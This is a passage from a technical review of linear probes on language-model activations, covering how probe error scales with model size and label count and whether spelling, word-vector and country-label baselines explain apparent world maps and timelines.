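Gains from size also depend on how many labelled examples the probe trains on. Wu and Wei found that larger models approach their best score with fewer labels. They described this with a second law, in which D is the number of labels:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

With no labels, the fraction at the end equals 1 and the error is 0.5, the same as guessing. As D grows, the fraction shrinks towards 0 and the error approaches E(N), the limit from the size law. The constant B, which is 3,400 for the all-layer probe on Qwen2.5, determines how many labels this takes. Because D is multiplied by √N, a model four times as large needs half as many labels to bring the fraction down to the same value.

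For the 7B model, the size law gives a limit of 0.098. With 1,000 labels, the fraction is 3,400/(3,400 + 1,000 × 2.65), or 0.56, so the predicted error is 0.098 + 0.56 × 0.402, or about 0.32. The same steps for the 72B model give about 0.18. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of labels.

| Labels | 7B | 72B | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
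| 3,000 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 30,000 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The benefit of the larger model is more than three times as large at 1,000 labels as at a million. It is also small with very few labels, because neither probe has learned much. Two studies of the same pair of models could therefore report quite different gains from size only because they trained their probes on different numbers of labels.

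The measured curves are less regular than the formula. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, the 7B model needed 2,132 labels to get halfway from guessing to its limit, and the 72B model needed 243. With those values the gap at 1,000 labels is about 0.23 instead of 0.14. At 5,000 labels the 3B model had a lower error than the 7B model, and the 14B model had a lower error than the 32B model. With more labels, the larger model in each pair had the lower error.

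### The single-layer probe

The constants in these examples belong to the all-layer probe, but Gurnee and Tegmark's probes are much closer to the single-layer one. For that probe on Qwen2.5, α is 0.279, so size helps it more. It also needs an extra constant g in the label law:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B^g / (B^g + (D√N)^g)

Here B is 304 and g is 0.61. The low B means the error starts falling after very few labels, and a g below 1 makes the rest of the fall more gradual. With 1,000 labels, 21% of the gap between guessing and the limit remains for the 7B model and 12% for the 72B model. With 10,000 labels, 6% and 3% remain. The main place and date datasets have 20,000 to 40,000 entities, so their probes may be fairly close to their limits, though a true-or-false label is not equivalent to a pair of coordinates.

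The single-layer probe benefits more from model size partly because it does poorly on small models. With a million labels, the all-layer probe's error was lower than the single-layer probe's by 0.08 at 0.5B and by less than 0.005 at 32B and 72B. From the smallest model to the largest, error therefore falls by about 0.20 for the single-layer probe and 0.12 for the all-layer probe. The difference of 0.08 reflects information that is already in the 0.5B model, but in other layers or at other tokens. Larger models are better organised in the sense that one activation contains nearly everything the all-layer probe can find. Replacing the linear formula with a small neural network on the same activation changed AUROC by only 0.001 on average across 13 models, so the single-layer probe was not held back by being linear.

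The choice of layer also affects comparisons between model sizes. At every size of Qwen2.5, the best single layer was between 64% and 80% of the way through the model. Using the last layer instead raised the error by 0.084 at 0.5B but by only 0.018 at 72B, so always probing the last layer would exaggerate the benefit of size. Gurnee and Tegmark avoid this in their table of Llama-2 scores by using layers 60% of the way through each model.

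### Width and depth

Wu and Wei's data also bear on whether wider activations explain the gains. Width in Qwen2.5 grows from 896 at 0.5B parameters to 8,192 at 72B, and the label law fits about as well with width in place of parameter count. Width and parameter count are so closely linked that a fitted curve cannot separate their effects.

Probes on wider models needed less training data, although their extra weights would normally call for more. The single-layer probe on the 0.5B model, with 896 weights, needed 1,788 labels to get halfway to its limit, while the probe on the 72B model, with 8,192 weights, needed 15. This weakens the objection to Takagi and colleagues' flat result for Llama 3.1 that 1,000 training entities seemed too few for such wide vectors.

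The 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 models are both 5,120 wide, so a single-layer probe has the same number of weights on each. Wu and Wei do not single out this pair, but they report that α for the single-layer probe was at least 0.14 between every two neighbouring sizes, which implies that the error was at least 10% lower on the 32B model than on the 14B model. The 32B model has more layers (64 instead of 48), but in three pairs of models with equal numbers of layers, the larger one still had the lower error with both probes on all six datasets.

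### Facts that small models already know

The fall in error on the truth dataset could come from larger models having stored more of its facts, many of which are obscure. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used statements about facts that are easy even for small models, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China" (only cities with more than 500,000 people) and "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". If a small model already has nearly all the facts, a gain from size must have another cause.

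They plotted the activations of three Llama-2 models along the two directions in which the activations varied most. In the 7B model, number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether the word "eighty" appeared. In the 13B model, true and false comparisons separated, but the direction that marked truth in "larger than" statements marked falsehood in "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, one direction marked truth in both. Probes also transferred better between topics in the larger models. Probes trained on number comparisons were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations in the 13B and 70B models.

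The signal reflects more than how probable the text is. Marks and Tegmark trained probes to separate likely from unlikely text, and these did worse than chance on datasets where the likely ending tends to be false. For example, the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France. However, their statements are too simple to show whether a probe detects truth or what people commonly believe. The plots suggest why larger models need fewer labels, since a probe can find a direction with fewer labels if it is among the strongest in the activations.

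Later work on negation found a similar trend with size but also showed how much the results depend on the layer. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on none of the topics in Llama-2 7B, four in both Llama-2 13B and Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B, and all six in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 70B. Beating chance is a weak test, and the comparison mixes two generations of models.

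Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, tested probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. A probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect from layer 4 of 32. Between layers 4 and 10, the same probe ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, and in the middle layers it ranked both kinds correctly. Bao and colleagues probed this model at about layer 12, where, by Poulis and colleagues' measurements, truth and the presence of "not" are still partly entangled, so some of the failures they attribute to weaker models may come from probing too early a layer. The near-perfect score from layer 4 also shows why easy datasets can hide the effect of model size, because an 8B model leaves almost no error for a larger one to remove.

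Another of Wu and Wei's datasets comes closer to separating which facts a model stores from how it organises them. In this dataset, a user makes a claim from the truth dataset, an assistant agrees, and the probe has to tell whether the claim is false. Wu and Wei kept only facts for which the instruction-tuned 0.5B Qwen2.5 model accepted the true statement and rejected the false one. By the fitted law, the error of the all-layer probe still fell from about 0.15 at 0.5B to 0.02 at 72B, with an α of 0.41, nearly twice that of the full truth dataset. If the smallest model already knew these facts, storing more facts could not explain this fall.

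The filter is weak, though, because a model that answered by tossing a coin would pass one pair in four, and only 71,708 of about 576,000 pairs, or one in eight, passed. The small model may therefore have guessed many of the retained facts without knowing them.

A model may also store facts first and organise them later. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements. The model memorised individual facts within a few steps. Much later it began to separate true from false statements along a line, which lowered its error in predicting the text that followed. On this account, a truth probe depends on stored facts, but the linear signal it detects develops later.

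### Facts given in the prompt

If stored facts drive much of the gain, size should matter less when the prompt contains all the necessary information. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, tested a task of this kind on Pythia. Each prompt paired several items with randomly chosen tasks, added unrelated text, then asked for one item's task. Memorised text doesn't help, because the pairs are new every time. They used a linear probe on a middle layer to predict the right task at the end of the question. Choosing at random among the tasks in the prompt would be right one time in six.

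At the end of training, the probe's accuracy was between 0.65 and 0.71 on the 1B, 1.4B and 6.9B models, and close to chance at 160M and 410M. The size law for Qwen2.5 predicts that going from 1B to 6.9B removes about a third of the error on stored facts. The pattern here is closer to a threshold, where a model needs to be large enough to keep track of the pairs and extra size beyond that adds little.

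This supports the view that size helps probes on stored facts because larger models store more, but the evidence is limited. It comes from only three model sizes, with one fixed layer probed in each. Ravulapalli and Chadha excluded the 2.8B model because its released checkpoints contained duplicate weights. A second version of the experiment chose the layer on separate data and reached 0.97 on the 1.4B model. The plateau around 0.7 is therefore at least partly due to the choice of layer, and it may hide differences between sizes.

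### Recognising a fact and placing it

Wu and Wei's size law has no lower limit on error, so the predicted error approaches zero as models grow. When they fitted formulas that allow a limit, the fitted limit was 0.002 or less. A limit this low is plausible for statements with a definite answer in Wikidata, but it need not hold for newspaper headlines, some of which may be impossible to date.

The laws also don't account for distance. Nine of the 37 relations have a place as the answer, such as where someone was born or which country something is in, and none has a date. The probe only has to detect whether the answer fits, so a model could register "Cusco is in Peru" as true because the two names often appear together in its training text, without holding any information about where Peru is. All false answers count the same, so a statement that puts a Bolivian town in Peru is as false as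 one that puts it in Finland. A probe for coordinates that made these mistakes would be off by a few hundred kilometres in the first case and more than 10,000 in the second.

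## What spelling and simple word vectors already predict

Wu and Wei wrote their true and false statements so that the wording would reveal little about which were true. The names in the place and date datasets are not controlled in this way, and cues such as the state in "Iowa's Dallas County" could account for much of a high R². Baselines that leave out the language model show how much.

### Control tasks

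In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced an earlier safeguard against the possibility that a probe might learn its task from the training labels instead of reading the answer from the model. They tested it on part-of-speech tagging, where a probe used activations from ELMo, an older language model, to sort each word of a sentence into one of 45 categories such as noun or verb. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might count as a preposition wherever it appeared. ELMo cannot have learned these tags, so the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag.

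A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%. The two probes did about equally well on the real tags, but the neural network could have done nearly as well by memorising. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's two scores its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the neural network. ELMo's first layer scored slightly higher than its second on real tags (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second layer had higher selectivity. Comparisons between models of different sizes could mislead in the same way if one model's activations are easier to memorise from.

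Researchers still use control tasks. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares each probe with one trained on labels that depend only on an activation's position in the model's written reasoning.

For places, however, shuffled or random labels are not much use as a control. In tagging, the same words occur in the training and test sentences, so memorising a random tag raises the test score. Each town occurs only once, so memorising random coordinates for the training towns doesn't help on the test towns, and the control score is close to chance for any model. The probes that Liétard and colleagues trained did much better than their control with shuffled coordinates, but a probe that relied entirely on place names ending in "-ville" would also beat it.

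### Floors and headroom

In *Conditional probing* (2021), Hewitt, Liang and two colleagues used a baseline input instead of a random task for comparison. They trained one probe on the baseline alone and another on the baseline together with the activation. The second probe's improvement over the first measures what the activation adds. Their baseline was the model's first layer, which holds a vector for each word regardless of the sentence around it.

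Garg takes the floor from simple inputs outside the model and pairs it with a ceiling, the best R² that the model's full input can give. The distance between them is the headroom, and the headroom share of a probe is

share = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A probe can score below the floor, which makes its share negative. The floor has that name because only the part of a score above it can be evidence that the activations hold something beyond the simple inputs.

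For the place and date datasets, Garg's simple inputs are counts of every run of two to four characters in a name. For example, "Oslo" gives Os, sl, lo, Osl, slo and Oslo. Garg fitted several predictors to these counts, including ridge regression, decision trees and a small neural network, chose the one that did best on part of the training data, and scored it once on Gurnee and Tegmark's test items. The predictors were trained only on names and their coordinates or dates, from which they can learn that "Iowa's" goes with a latitude of about 42, or that names ending in "-stan" belong in Asia.

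A name's characters contain all the information the language model receives, and a person with a good atlas could in principle score almost perfectly from them. The spelling baseline measures only what a predictor can learn about spelling from the probe's own training items. Any improvement over this baseline has to come from the model's training on other text or from its processing of the name.

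| Dataset | Spelling floor (R²) | 95% interval | Headroom share, 7B | Headroom share, 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World places | 0.61 | 0.59 to 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.44 to 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.29 to 0.37 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.59 to 0.62 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.05 to 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
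| Headlines | 0.45 | 0.43 to 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

For the headlines, the linear probe on the 7B Llama-2 model has an R² of 0.564, and the floor is 0.45. With a ceiling of 1, the probe's share of the possible improvement over the floor is (0.564 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.45), or 0.21. For the 70B model, the share is (0.746 − 0.45)/(1 − 0.45), or 0.54. Most of the 7B probe's score is available from the spelling.

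The floors also change how the datasets compare. At 7B, historical figures and songs, films and books have almost the same R² (0.785 and 0.788), but their headroom shares are 0.46 and 0.75. Spelling alone predicts a good deal about when someone died, because names follow the fashions of their period, but it predicts little about when a song came out. Garg suggests that the result for songs is because all works by one creator are on the same side of the split, so what a predictor learns about one singer's titles doesn't help with another's. The floor for songs, films and books is uncertain, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it, because the 70B model's share is between 0.85 and 0.88 anywhere in the interval.

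### What the floor does to the size effect

All six headroom shares rise from 7B to 70B. This is less informative than it sounds, because the floor is the same for both models, and subtracting the same number from two scores leaves the difference between them unchanged. With a ceiling of 1 there is a further identity:

1 − share = (1 − R²) / (1 − floor)

The 70B model leaves 42% less of the variance in headline dates unexplained than the 7B model does. The share of the headroom it leaves uncovered is also 42% smaller, whatever the floor.

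The floor does change how much of the small model's score counts as the model's own contribution. For world places, the 7B probe scores 0.271 above the floor and the 70B probe 0.301 above it, so the smaller model's contribution is 90% of the larger one's. The same ratio is 87% for songs, films and books, 84% for US places and 79% for historical figures, but only 39% for headlines. Having ten times as many parameters therefore increases the model's contribution modestly on most of the datasets and more than doubles it for headlines, where inference from the content probably matters most.

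Garg sets the ceiling to 1 because nobody can estimate the real one. Finding the best possible score from a city's name would take knowledge that the probe's training data cannot supply. Since 1 is the highest possible value, setting the ceiling there can only lower a positive share. If the true ceiling for headlines were 0.9, the shares would be 0.25 and 0.66 instead of 0.21 and 0.54. Their ratio would still be 2.6, because both have the same denominator. Errors in the floor have the opposite effect, since a better spelling predictor would raise the floor and lower every share. Garg therefore treats the shares as approximate.

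### New York City

New York is the exception among the six datasets. Spelling predicts location there with an R² of 0.33, so the 7B and 13B models score below this baseline, and the 70B model, at 0.359, is within its margin of error. Gurnee and Tegmark took the jump at 70B as a hint of city-level maps, but Garg points out that many of the names contain a borough or a number, and that a larger model may make better use of such cues. We can't distinguish between the two explanations from the published scores.

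Activations can do worse than the spelling of the name that produced them because the probe reads only the last token's vector, and attention has to carry the borough or number there from earlier in the name. Predicting the next word doesn't particularly require the model to keep every detail of the spelling in a form that a linear formula can read. On the 7B model, a neural-network probe reached an R² of 0.204, no better than the linear one.

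This shows a weakness in comparing two separate predictors. If the probe were given the spelling counts and the activations together, as in *Conditional probing*, it should reach about 0.33 or more even for the 7B model, and the gain from model size would shrink. Some of the gain on the other five datasets could also come from spelling, if larger models keep more of it at the last token. Garg ran combined probes on a simulated statistics task and on OthelloGPT, but not on places or dates, so the size of this effect is unknown.

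Garg's floors for true and false statements are also relevant to model size. For Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons, a predictor that uses only the wording is 99% accurate on "larger than" statements and 97% accurate on "smaller than" statements. If it trains on "larger than" and is scored on "smaller than", it gets every item wrong, because the same wording now signals the opposite answer. The probe on the 13B model got 7% right in this test, much like the wording predictor. The probe on the 70B model got 55%, only slightly better than guessing, but it depended much less on wording.

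The trend doesn't hold everywhere. The 13B probe transferred between plain and negated statements about cities with 75% accuracy, while the 70B probe reached only 37%. The high transfer from number comparisons to Spanish translations is harder to attribute to wording, since the wording predictor was at chance (49%).

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a related rule. It counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if the probe beats both a classifier trained on the question's text and always guessing the most common answer.

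### Averaged word vectors

Static word vectors, unlike spelling, include some of what text says about a place, and researchers knew long before current language models that word statistics contain geographic information. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language encodes geographical information*, computed how similar the 50 largest US cities were in newspaper text, used the similarities to place the cities in two dimensions, and found that their positions correlated with their real longitudes and latitudes. *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes* (2015) used regression on word vectors to predict facts about countries and cities, much as probes do now. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, showed that a linear probe can also recover years from static word vectors.

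Barenholtz applied the idea to Gurnee and Tegmark's world places and historical figures, keeping their split between training and test items. He used three published sets of word vectors (GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText), each with 300 numbers per word. For names of several words, he averaged the words' vectors, which ignores word order. He then fitted ridge probes, and R² was between 0.50 and 0.59 for places and between 0.42 and 0.57 for years of death.

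This is no better than Garg's spelling floors of 0.61 and 0.60, which come from predictors trained on no text except the training names. The comparison is rough because Barenholtz used only a linear probe and had to leave out the 8% to 15% of places whose names contain no word in the vectors' vocabulary. But it suggests that averaged word vectors are a weak baseline. Spelling and word associations probably contain partly different cues, so a predictor using both might well score higher than either alone, though neither study tried this.

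To see what the probe might be using, Barenholtz looked for the words whose GloVe vectors are most similar to those of the names of places in a given direction. Eastern places are closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and western ones to "ucla" and "purdue", both American universities. Southern places are closer to words like "mozambican" and "dengue". The similarity between a place's name and a single word can correlate with the place's latitude or longitude at up to 0.45.

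Barenholtz also extracted activations from Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B for the same test items. For latitude, R² was 0.47 with GloVe, 0.76 with Pythia and 0.88 with Llama-2. For year of death it was 0.50, 0.70 and 0.78.

When Barenholtz compressed each model's activations to 300 numbers, the length of the word vectors, R² fell by only 0.01 to 0.03. For latitude, the compressed scores were 0.74 for Pythia and 0.86 for Llama-2, a gap of 0.12, the same as without compression. This is better evidence against the width explanation than Godey and colleagues' test with duplicated vectors, because every probe here has the same number of inputs. However, the two models come from different families, and Llama-2 was trained on far more text.

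Barenholtz also averaged the vectors that each model assigns to a name's tokens before its first layer. Probes on these averages scored almost the same for both models, with 0.52 for Pythia and 0.53 for Llama-2 on latitude, and 0.52 for both on year of death. The gap between the models therefore arises in their layers, which combine the tokens and can add stored information about the name.

Much of the information the probe uses from the activations is also in the word vectors. Barenholtz fitted a linear map from static vectors to activations and subtracted the part of the activations that it predicted. That part was a third or less of the variation in the activations, but removing it cut Llama-2's R² for latitude from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the set of vectors, and Pythia's from 0.76 to between 0.20 and 0.29. Removing the same amount of variation along random directions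 left the scores almost unchanged. Adding GloVe's vectors to the activations raised R² by at most 0.01. So for world places and historical figures, the activations already include nearly everything useful in these word vectors, whereas the New York activations lack some of the useful information in spelling.

### One vector per place or person

An averaged word vector cannot distinguish two places called Springfield. For a stronger baseline, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector of 300 numbers for each Wikipedia article. Each vector is trained to predict the words around links to its article and the articles linked with it. No network processes the name, and the vector is the same in every context. These vectors exist for 89% of the places and 63% of the historical figures, and the table covers only those items. The median error is the distance or number of years within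 which half of the predictions fall.

| Input to the probe | Places, R² (latitude / longitude) | Median error (km) | Figures, R² | Median error (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec words, averaged | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec entity vector | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 | 124 |
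| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 | 84 |

The entity vectors match Pythia-2.8B's R² on places and exceed it on years of death. Their R² is about 0.11 lower than Llama-2-7B's on places and not statistically different from it on years of death. The entity vectors and the averaged words in the row above come from the same training text, so the gain from 0.61 to 0.79 for latitude is due to having a vector for the right entity instead of a mixture of words.

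On places, the baseline entity vectors tie with Pythia on R², but their median error is twice as large. This can happen because R² depends on squared errors, so a few very bad predictions count heavily. In an invented example, one method misses all of five towns by 2,400 km, while another misses four by 1,000 km and the fifth by 5,000 km. Their average squared errors are almost equal, at 5.76 and 5.8 million, but their median errors are 2,400 and 1,000 km. Pythia's results look like the second case. It places most towns fairly well and probably gets a minority badly wrong, perhaps because it has confused the name with another or never learned it. The entity vectors put almost every place in roughly the right region but locate few precisely.

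### How much the baseline proves

Barenholtz concludes that decoding accuracy alone cannot distinguish a representation of the world from associations between words. The results support this. A probe on a fixed table of word vectors gets an R² of about 0.8 on both targets, including on items it was not trained on, even though the table does not compute a map when it receives a name.

But the entity vectors have two large advantages over a language model. Each vector already belongs to a known entity, whereas a language model has to work out from the name alone which person or place it refers to. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, which is the source of the world places, and the words around a link to a town's article will often include its region or country. Barenholtz acknowledges both points and presents the entity vectors as proof that associations can be enough once the referent is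 known, not as a fair competitor to a language model.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model requires that no equally simple function can read the same thing from the input. Garg's spelling counts are a fair test under this definition because they come directly from the input, but the entity vectors are not, because somebody has to look up the right article first.

Treating word associations and maps as alternatives is also a problem. If the statistics of text place neighbouring towns close together, as Karkada and colleagues argue, then good word vectors may themselves contain a rough map. A language model that only matched this baseline could therefore still have a map, though an unremarkable one.

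The largest model Barenholtz probed has 7B parameters, but the strongest claims are about much larger models. On the full set of historical figures, Gurnee and Tegmark's R² rises by 0.05 from 7B to 70B. If it rose as much on the figures with entity vectors, the 70B model would slightly beat the baseline, which the 7B model only matches. On places, the existing lead over the baseline would widen slightly. Barenholtz recommends running the baseline against larger models, which would test this directly.

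In Barenholtz's results, every method did worse on items without an entity vector, probably because many of them are more obscure. If a stronger model's advantage came only from storing facts about obscure entities, Llama-2's lead over Pythia should have been clearly larger on these items. This was true only for longitude, where the lead was 0.14 without a vector and 0.09 with one. For latitude, it was 0.11 without a vector (0.70 against 0.59) and 0.12 with one (0.89 against 0.77). For years of death, it was 0.08 without a vector and 0.09 with one. The test is crude, because a missing vector can also mean that Barenholtz found no article matching the name, and only 695 test places lacked a vector.

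In both studies, larger or better-trained models beat a simple baseline by a wider margin. More stored facts would produce this result, and so would a better map, because spelling and averaged word vectors contain little of either. In Barenholtz's breakdown of the errors, most of the transformers' lead over word vectors comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century.

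## Whether probes read positions or only countries and centuries

A probe can put a town in the right country even if the model has no map, by assigning the right latitude and longitude to each country label in the model. Gurnee and Tegmark expect models to have these labels, so the objection applies to their results.

### A map made of country labels

Suppose a model's activations have only three numbers, one per country, and every town in a country lies at the same latitude.

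| Country | Activation | Latitude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Norway | (1, 0, 0) | 60 |
| Egypt | (0, 1, 0) | 30 |
| Uganda | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

A probe with the weights 60, 30 and 0 predicts 1×60 + 0×30 + 0×0 = 60 for any Norwegian town, including towns outside its training data. It is also exact for Egypt and Uganda, so R² is 1. But the three activations are equally far from each other, and nothing in the model puts Egypt between Norway and Uganda. The order comes from the latitudes the researcher trained the probe on.

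If the probe is trained without Norway, the first number is 0 for every training town. A weight on that number would add to the ridge penalty without reducing the error, so the regression leaves the weight at 0. For a Norwegian town, the probe predicts only the constant term that regression software normally adds. With equal numbers of Egyptian and Ugandan towns in training, the constant is their average latitude, 15, and the probe misses by 45 degrees. A larger model with the same kind of labels would do no better.

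If the activation instead held a single number that rises with latitude, such as 6 for Norway, 3 for Egypt and 0 for Uganda, a probe trained on Egypt and Uganda would learn a weight of 10 and put Norway at latitude 60.

Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, made the objection more bluntly. They gave a small, untrained neural network with random weights the noisy coordinates of places in ten countries, mixed with many random numbers. A ridge probe on the network's activations still produced a rough world map of places outside the probe's training data. This shows that a probe can produce a map from an untrained network, but it is weak evidence about models that learn from text, because the coordinates were in the input.

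### How high a country label can score

Countries cover a range of latitudes, so a country label cannot give a perfect score, but it comes close. Without using the language model, Barenholtz predicted each test place's position as the average position of the training places in its true country. R² was 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. For historical figures, the same procedure with the true century of death gave an R² of 1.00 after rounding.

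The best linear probe on Llama-2 70B has an R² of 0.911 for world places and 0.835 for historical figures. Knowing only the country or the century would give a higher R² in each case. The rise for world places from 0.881 at 7B to 0.911 at 70B could therefore come entirely from larger models assigning more places to the right country. R² also barely reflects location within a country, because differences between towns in the same country make up only about 4% of the variation in latitude and 3% in longitude.

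### Leaving out a country, a state or a decade

Gurnee and Tegmark left one block of data at a time out of the probe's training data and averaged the proximity error over these blocks. Depending on the dataset, a block was a country, US state, New York borough, century, decade or year. The table compares this average with the error for the same blocks under the ordinary random split, where the probe was trained on other items from each block.

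| Dataset | Block | Ordinary, 7B | 13B | 70B | Left out, 7B | 13B | 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World places | Country | 0.071 | 0.068 | 0.071 | 0.170 | 0.156 | 0.164 |
| US places | State | 0.144 | 0.144 | 0.121 | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | Borough | 0.331 | 0.319 | 0.262 | 0.473 | 0.470 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.129 | 0.121 | 0.115 | 0.133 | 0.126 | 0.119 |
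| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.147 | 0.141 | 0.105 | 0.158 | 0.152 | 0.122 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.258 | 0.223 | 0.182 | 0.264 | 0.235 | 0.200 |

Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that the probes do worse on left-out blocks, especially for places, but clearly better than random guessing, which gives 0.5. That is an easy standard, because a probe with no information about a missing country would predict the centre of its training data, like the probe in the Norway example, rather than a random place. Suppose that places are spread evenly over a disc and that the probe locates everything outside the missing country exactly. For a town at the edge of the disc, 39% of places are closer to it than the centre is, while for a town near the centre almost none are. The average over the disc is about 0.29, and the same calculation for dates spread evenly along a line gives 0.375.

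These figures are rough because real places cluster. They suggest that the errors of 0.16 to 0.19 for left-out countries and states are better than those of a probe with no information, but by less than a comparison with 0.5 implies. The errors for left-out boroughs are worse than 0.29 at every size. Garg notes that this agrees with his finding that spelling alone can explain the New York scores.

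The effect of model size differs sharply between places and dates. For world places, the left-out error fell from 0.170 at 7B to 0.164 at 70B, and the 13B model had the lowest error of the three. For US places, the ordinary error fell by 0.023 from 7B to 70B, but the left-out error fell by only 0.004, so the 70B model hardly improved the placing of towns in states missing from the probe's training data. A better-ordered map should have reduced both errors, so these results favour the explanation that the larger model is better at sorting places into known states and countries.

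For dates, most of the gain carried over to unseen blocks. The left-out error for headlines fell by 0.064, compared with 0.076 for the ordinary error. For songs, films and books, they fell by 0.036 and 0.042, and for historical figures both fell by 0.014. This is the best evidence in these tests that larger models have a better-ordered timeline.

However, a missing year usually has neighbours on both sides, so a probe can estimate it from labels that cover several years. For example, a headline that mentions President Obama most likely dates from 2010 to 2016 in this dataset. If the probe's training data lack 2013, the average of the six remaining years is still 2013. A larger model that recognises more people and events would give the probe more such labels, which would reduce the error on left-out years even if the model had no timeline. Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that their test cannot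 exclude a hierarchy of labels whose boundaries differ from those of the blocks.

### Why the ordinary error for world places did not fall

Although R² rose, the ordinary proximity error for world places was the same at 7B and 70B, partly because it is an average that gives every country equal weight. Barenholtz's test set has 6,690 of these places in 273 countries and territories, or about 25 each, so countries with few test places strongly affect that average. When Gurnee and Tegmark averaged over types of place instead of countries, the ordinary error fell from 0.120 to 0.113.

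R² and proximity error can also respond differently to the same correction. Suppose a probe misses a Siberian town by 3,000 km on a small model and by 1,500 km on a large one. The town's squared error falls by three-quarters, which raises R². But few of the listed places are in Siberia, so the number of places closer to the town than its prediction barely changes. Improving a few very bad predictions in regions with few listed places could therefore raise R² and leave the proximity error almost unchanged.

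### The right direction but the wrong place

Gurnee and Tegmark also plotted the centre of the probe's predictions for each left-out country alongside the country's true centre and the average position of the training data. The predictions tended to lie in the correct direction but at the wrong position, and the same happened for US states. They took this as weak evidence that the probe reads features the model has learned but memorises how to convert the model's coordinates into degrees.

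Regional labels could produce the same pattern. Suppose the training data contain equal numbers of Swedish towns at latitude 60 and Ugandan towns at latitude 0. The Swedish towns are labelled "Sweden" and "Nordic", and the Ugandan towns "Uganda" and "East African". The constant is 30, so the two Swedish labels must add another 30. Ridge regression divides this equally between them, because the penalty is 15² + 15² = 450 for two weights of 15 and 30² = 900 for a single weight of 30. The Ugandan labels get −15 each.

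Norway, which is not in the probe's training data, has the labels "Norway" and "Nordic". The "Norway" label has a weight of 0, so the prediction is the average of 30 plus 15 for "Nordic", or 45. This is in the right direction from the average, but only half as far as it should be. With more Nordic countries in the training data, the "Nordic" label would get a larger share of the weight and the prediction would be closer to the true value of 60. The plots therefore make it unlikely that the model has only one label per country, but they are consistent with both a map and a set of labels at several scales.

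### Leaving out a type of place

A probe might also combine separate directions for the latitudes of cities and lakes, in which case the model would have no common coordinate for both. Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out a whole type of entity, such as books, but only for types that make up less than half of a dataset. This is partly why the ordinary errors differ from those in the previous table.

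| Dataset | Ordinary, 7B | 13B | 70B | Type left out, 7B | 13B | 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World places | 0.120 | 0.117 | 0.113 | 0.151 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| US places | 0.206 | 0.197 | 0.173 | 0.262 | 0.259 | 0.203 |
| New York City places | 0.313 | 0.310 | 0.266 | 0.367 | 0.377 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | 0.164 | 0.153 | 0.149 | 0.168 | 0.159 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.224 | 0.207 | 0.159 | 0.305 | 0.283 | 0.271 |
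| Headlines | 0.199 | 0.171 | 0.144 | 0.289 | 0.266 | 0.219 |

The probes mostly worked on types they weren't trained on. The main exception was songs, films and books, which the probe still put in roughly the right order. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that its dates for them were off by a constant amount because the types are unevenly distributed over time.

This test doesn't distinguish maps from labels, because a probe that read only state labels would pass if the model used the same labels for every type of place, such as colleges and counties. For US places, the error on unseen types fell from 0.262 with the 7B model to 0.203 with the 70B model, while the error on unseen states hardly changed. Both results would follow if the larger model applied the same state labels more consistently across types of place.

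A place's type can also be a cue to its location. Gurnee and Tegmark noticed that the United Kingdom has many more railway stations in the world dataset than any other country. A probe could therefore learn to shift its predictions towards Britain for anything that looks like a station.

### Leaving out a whole continent

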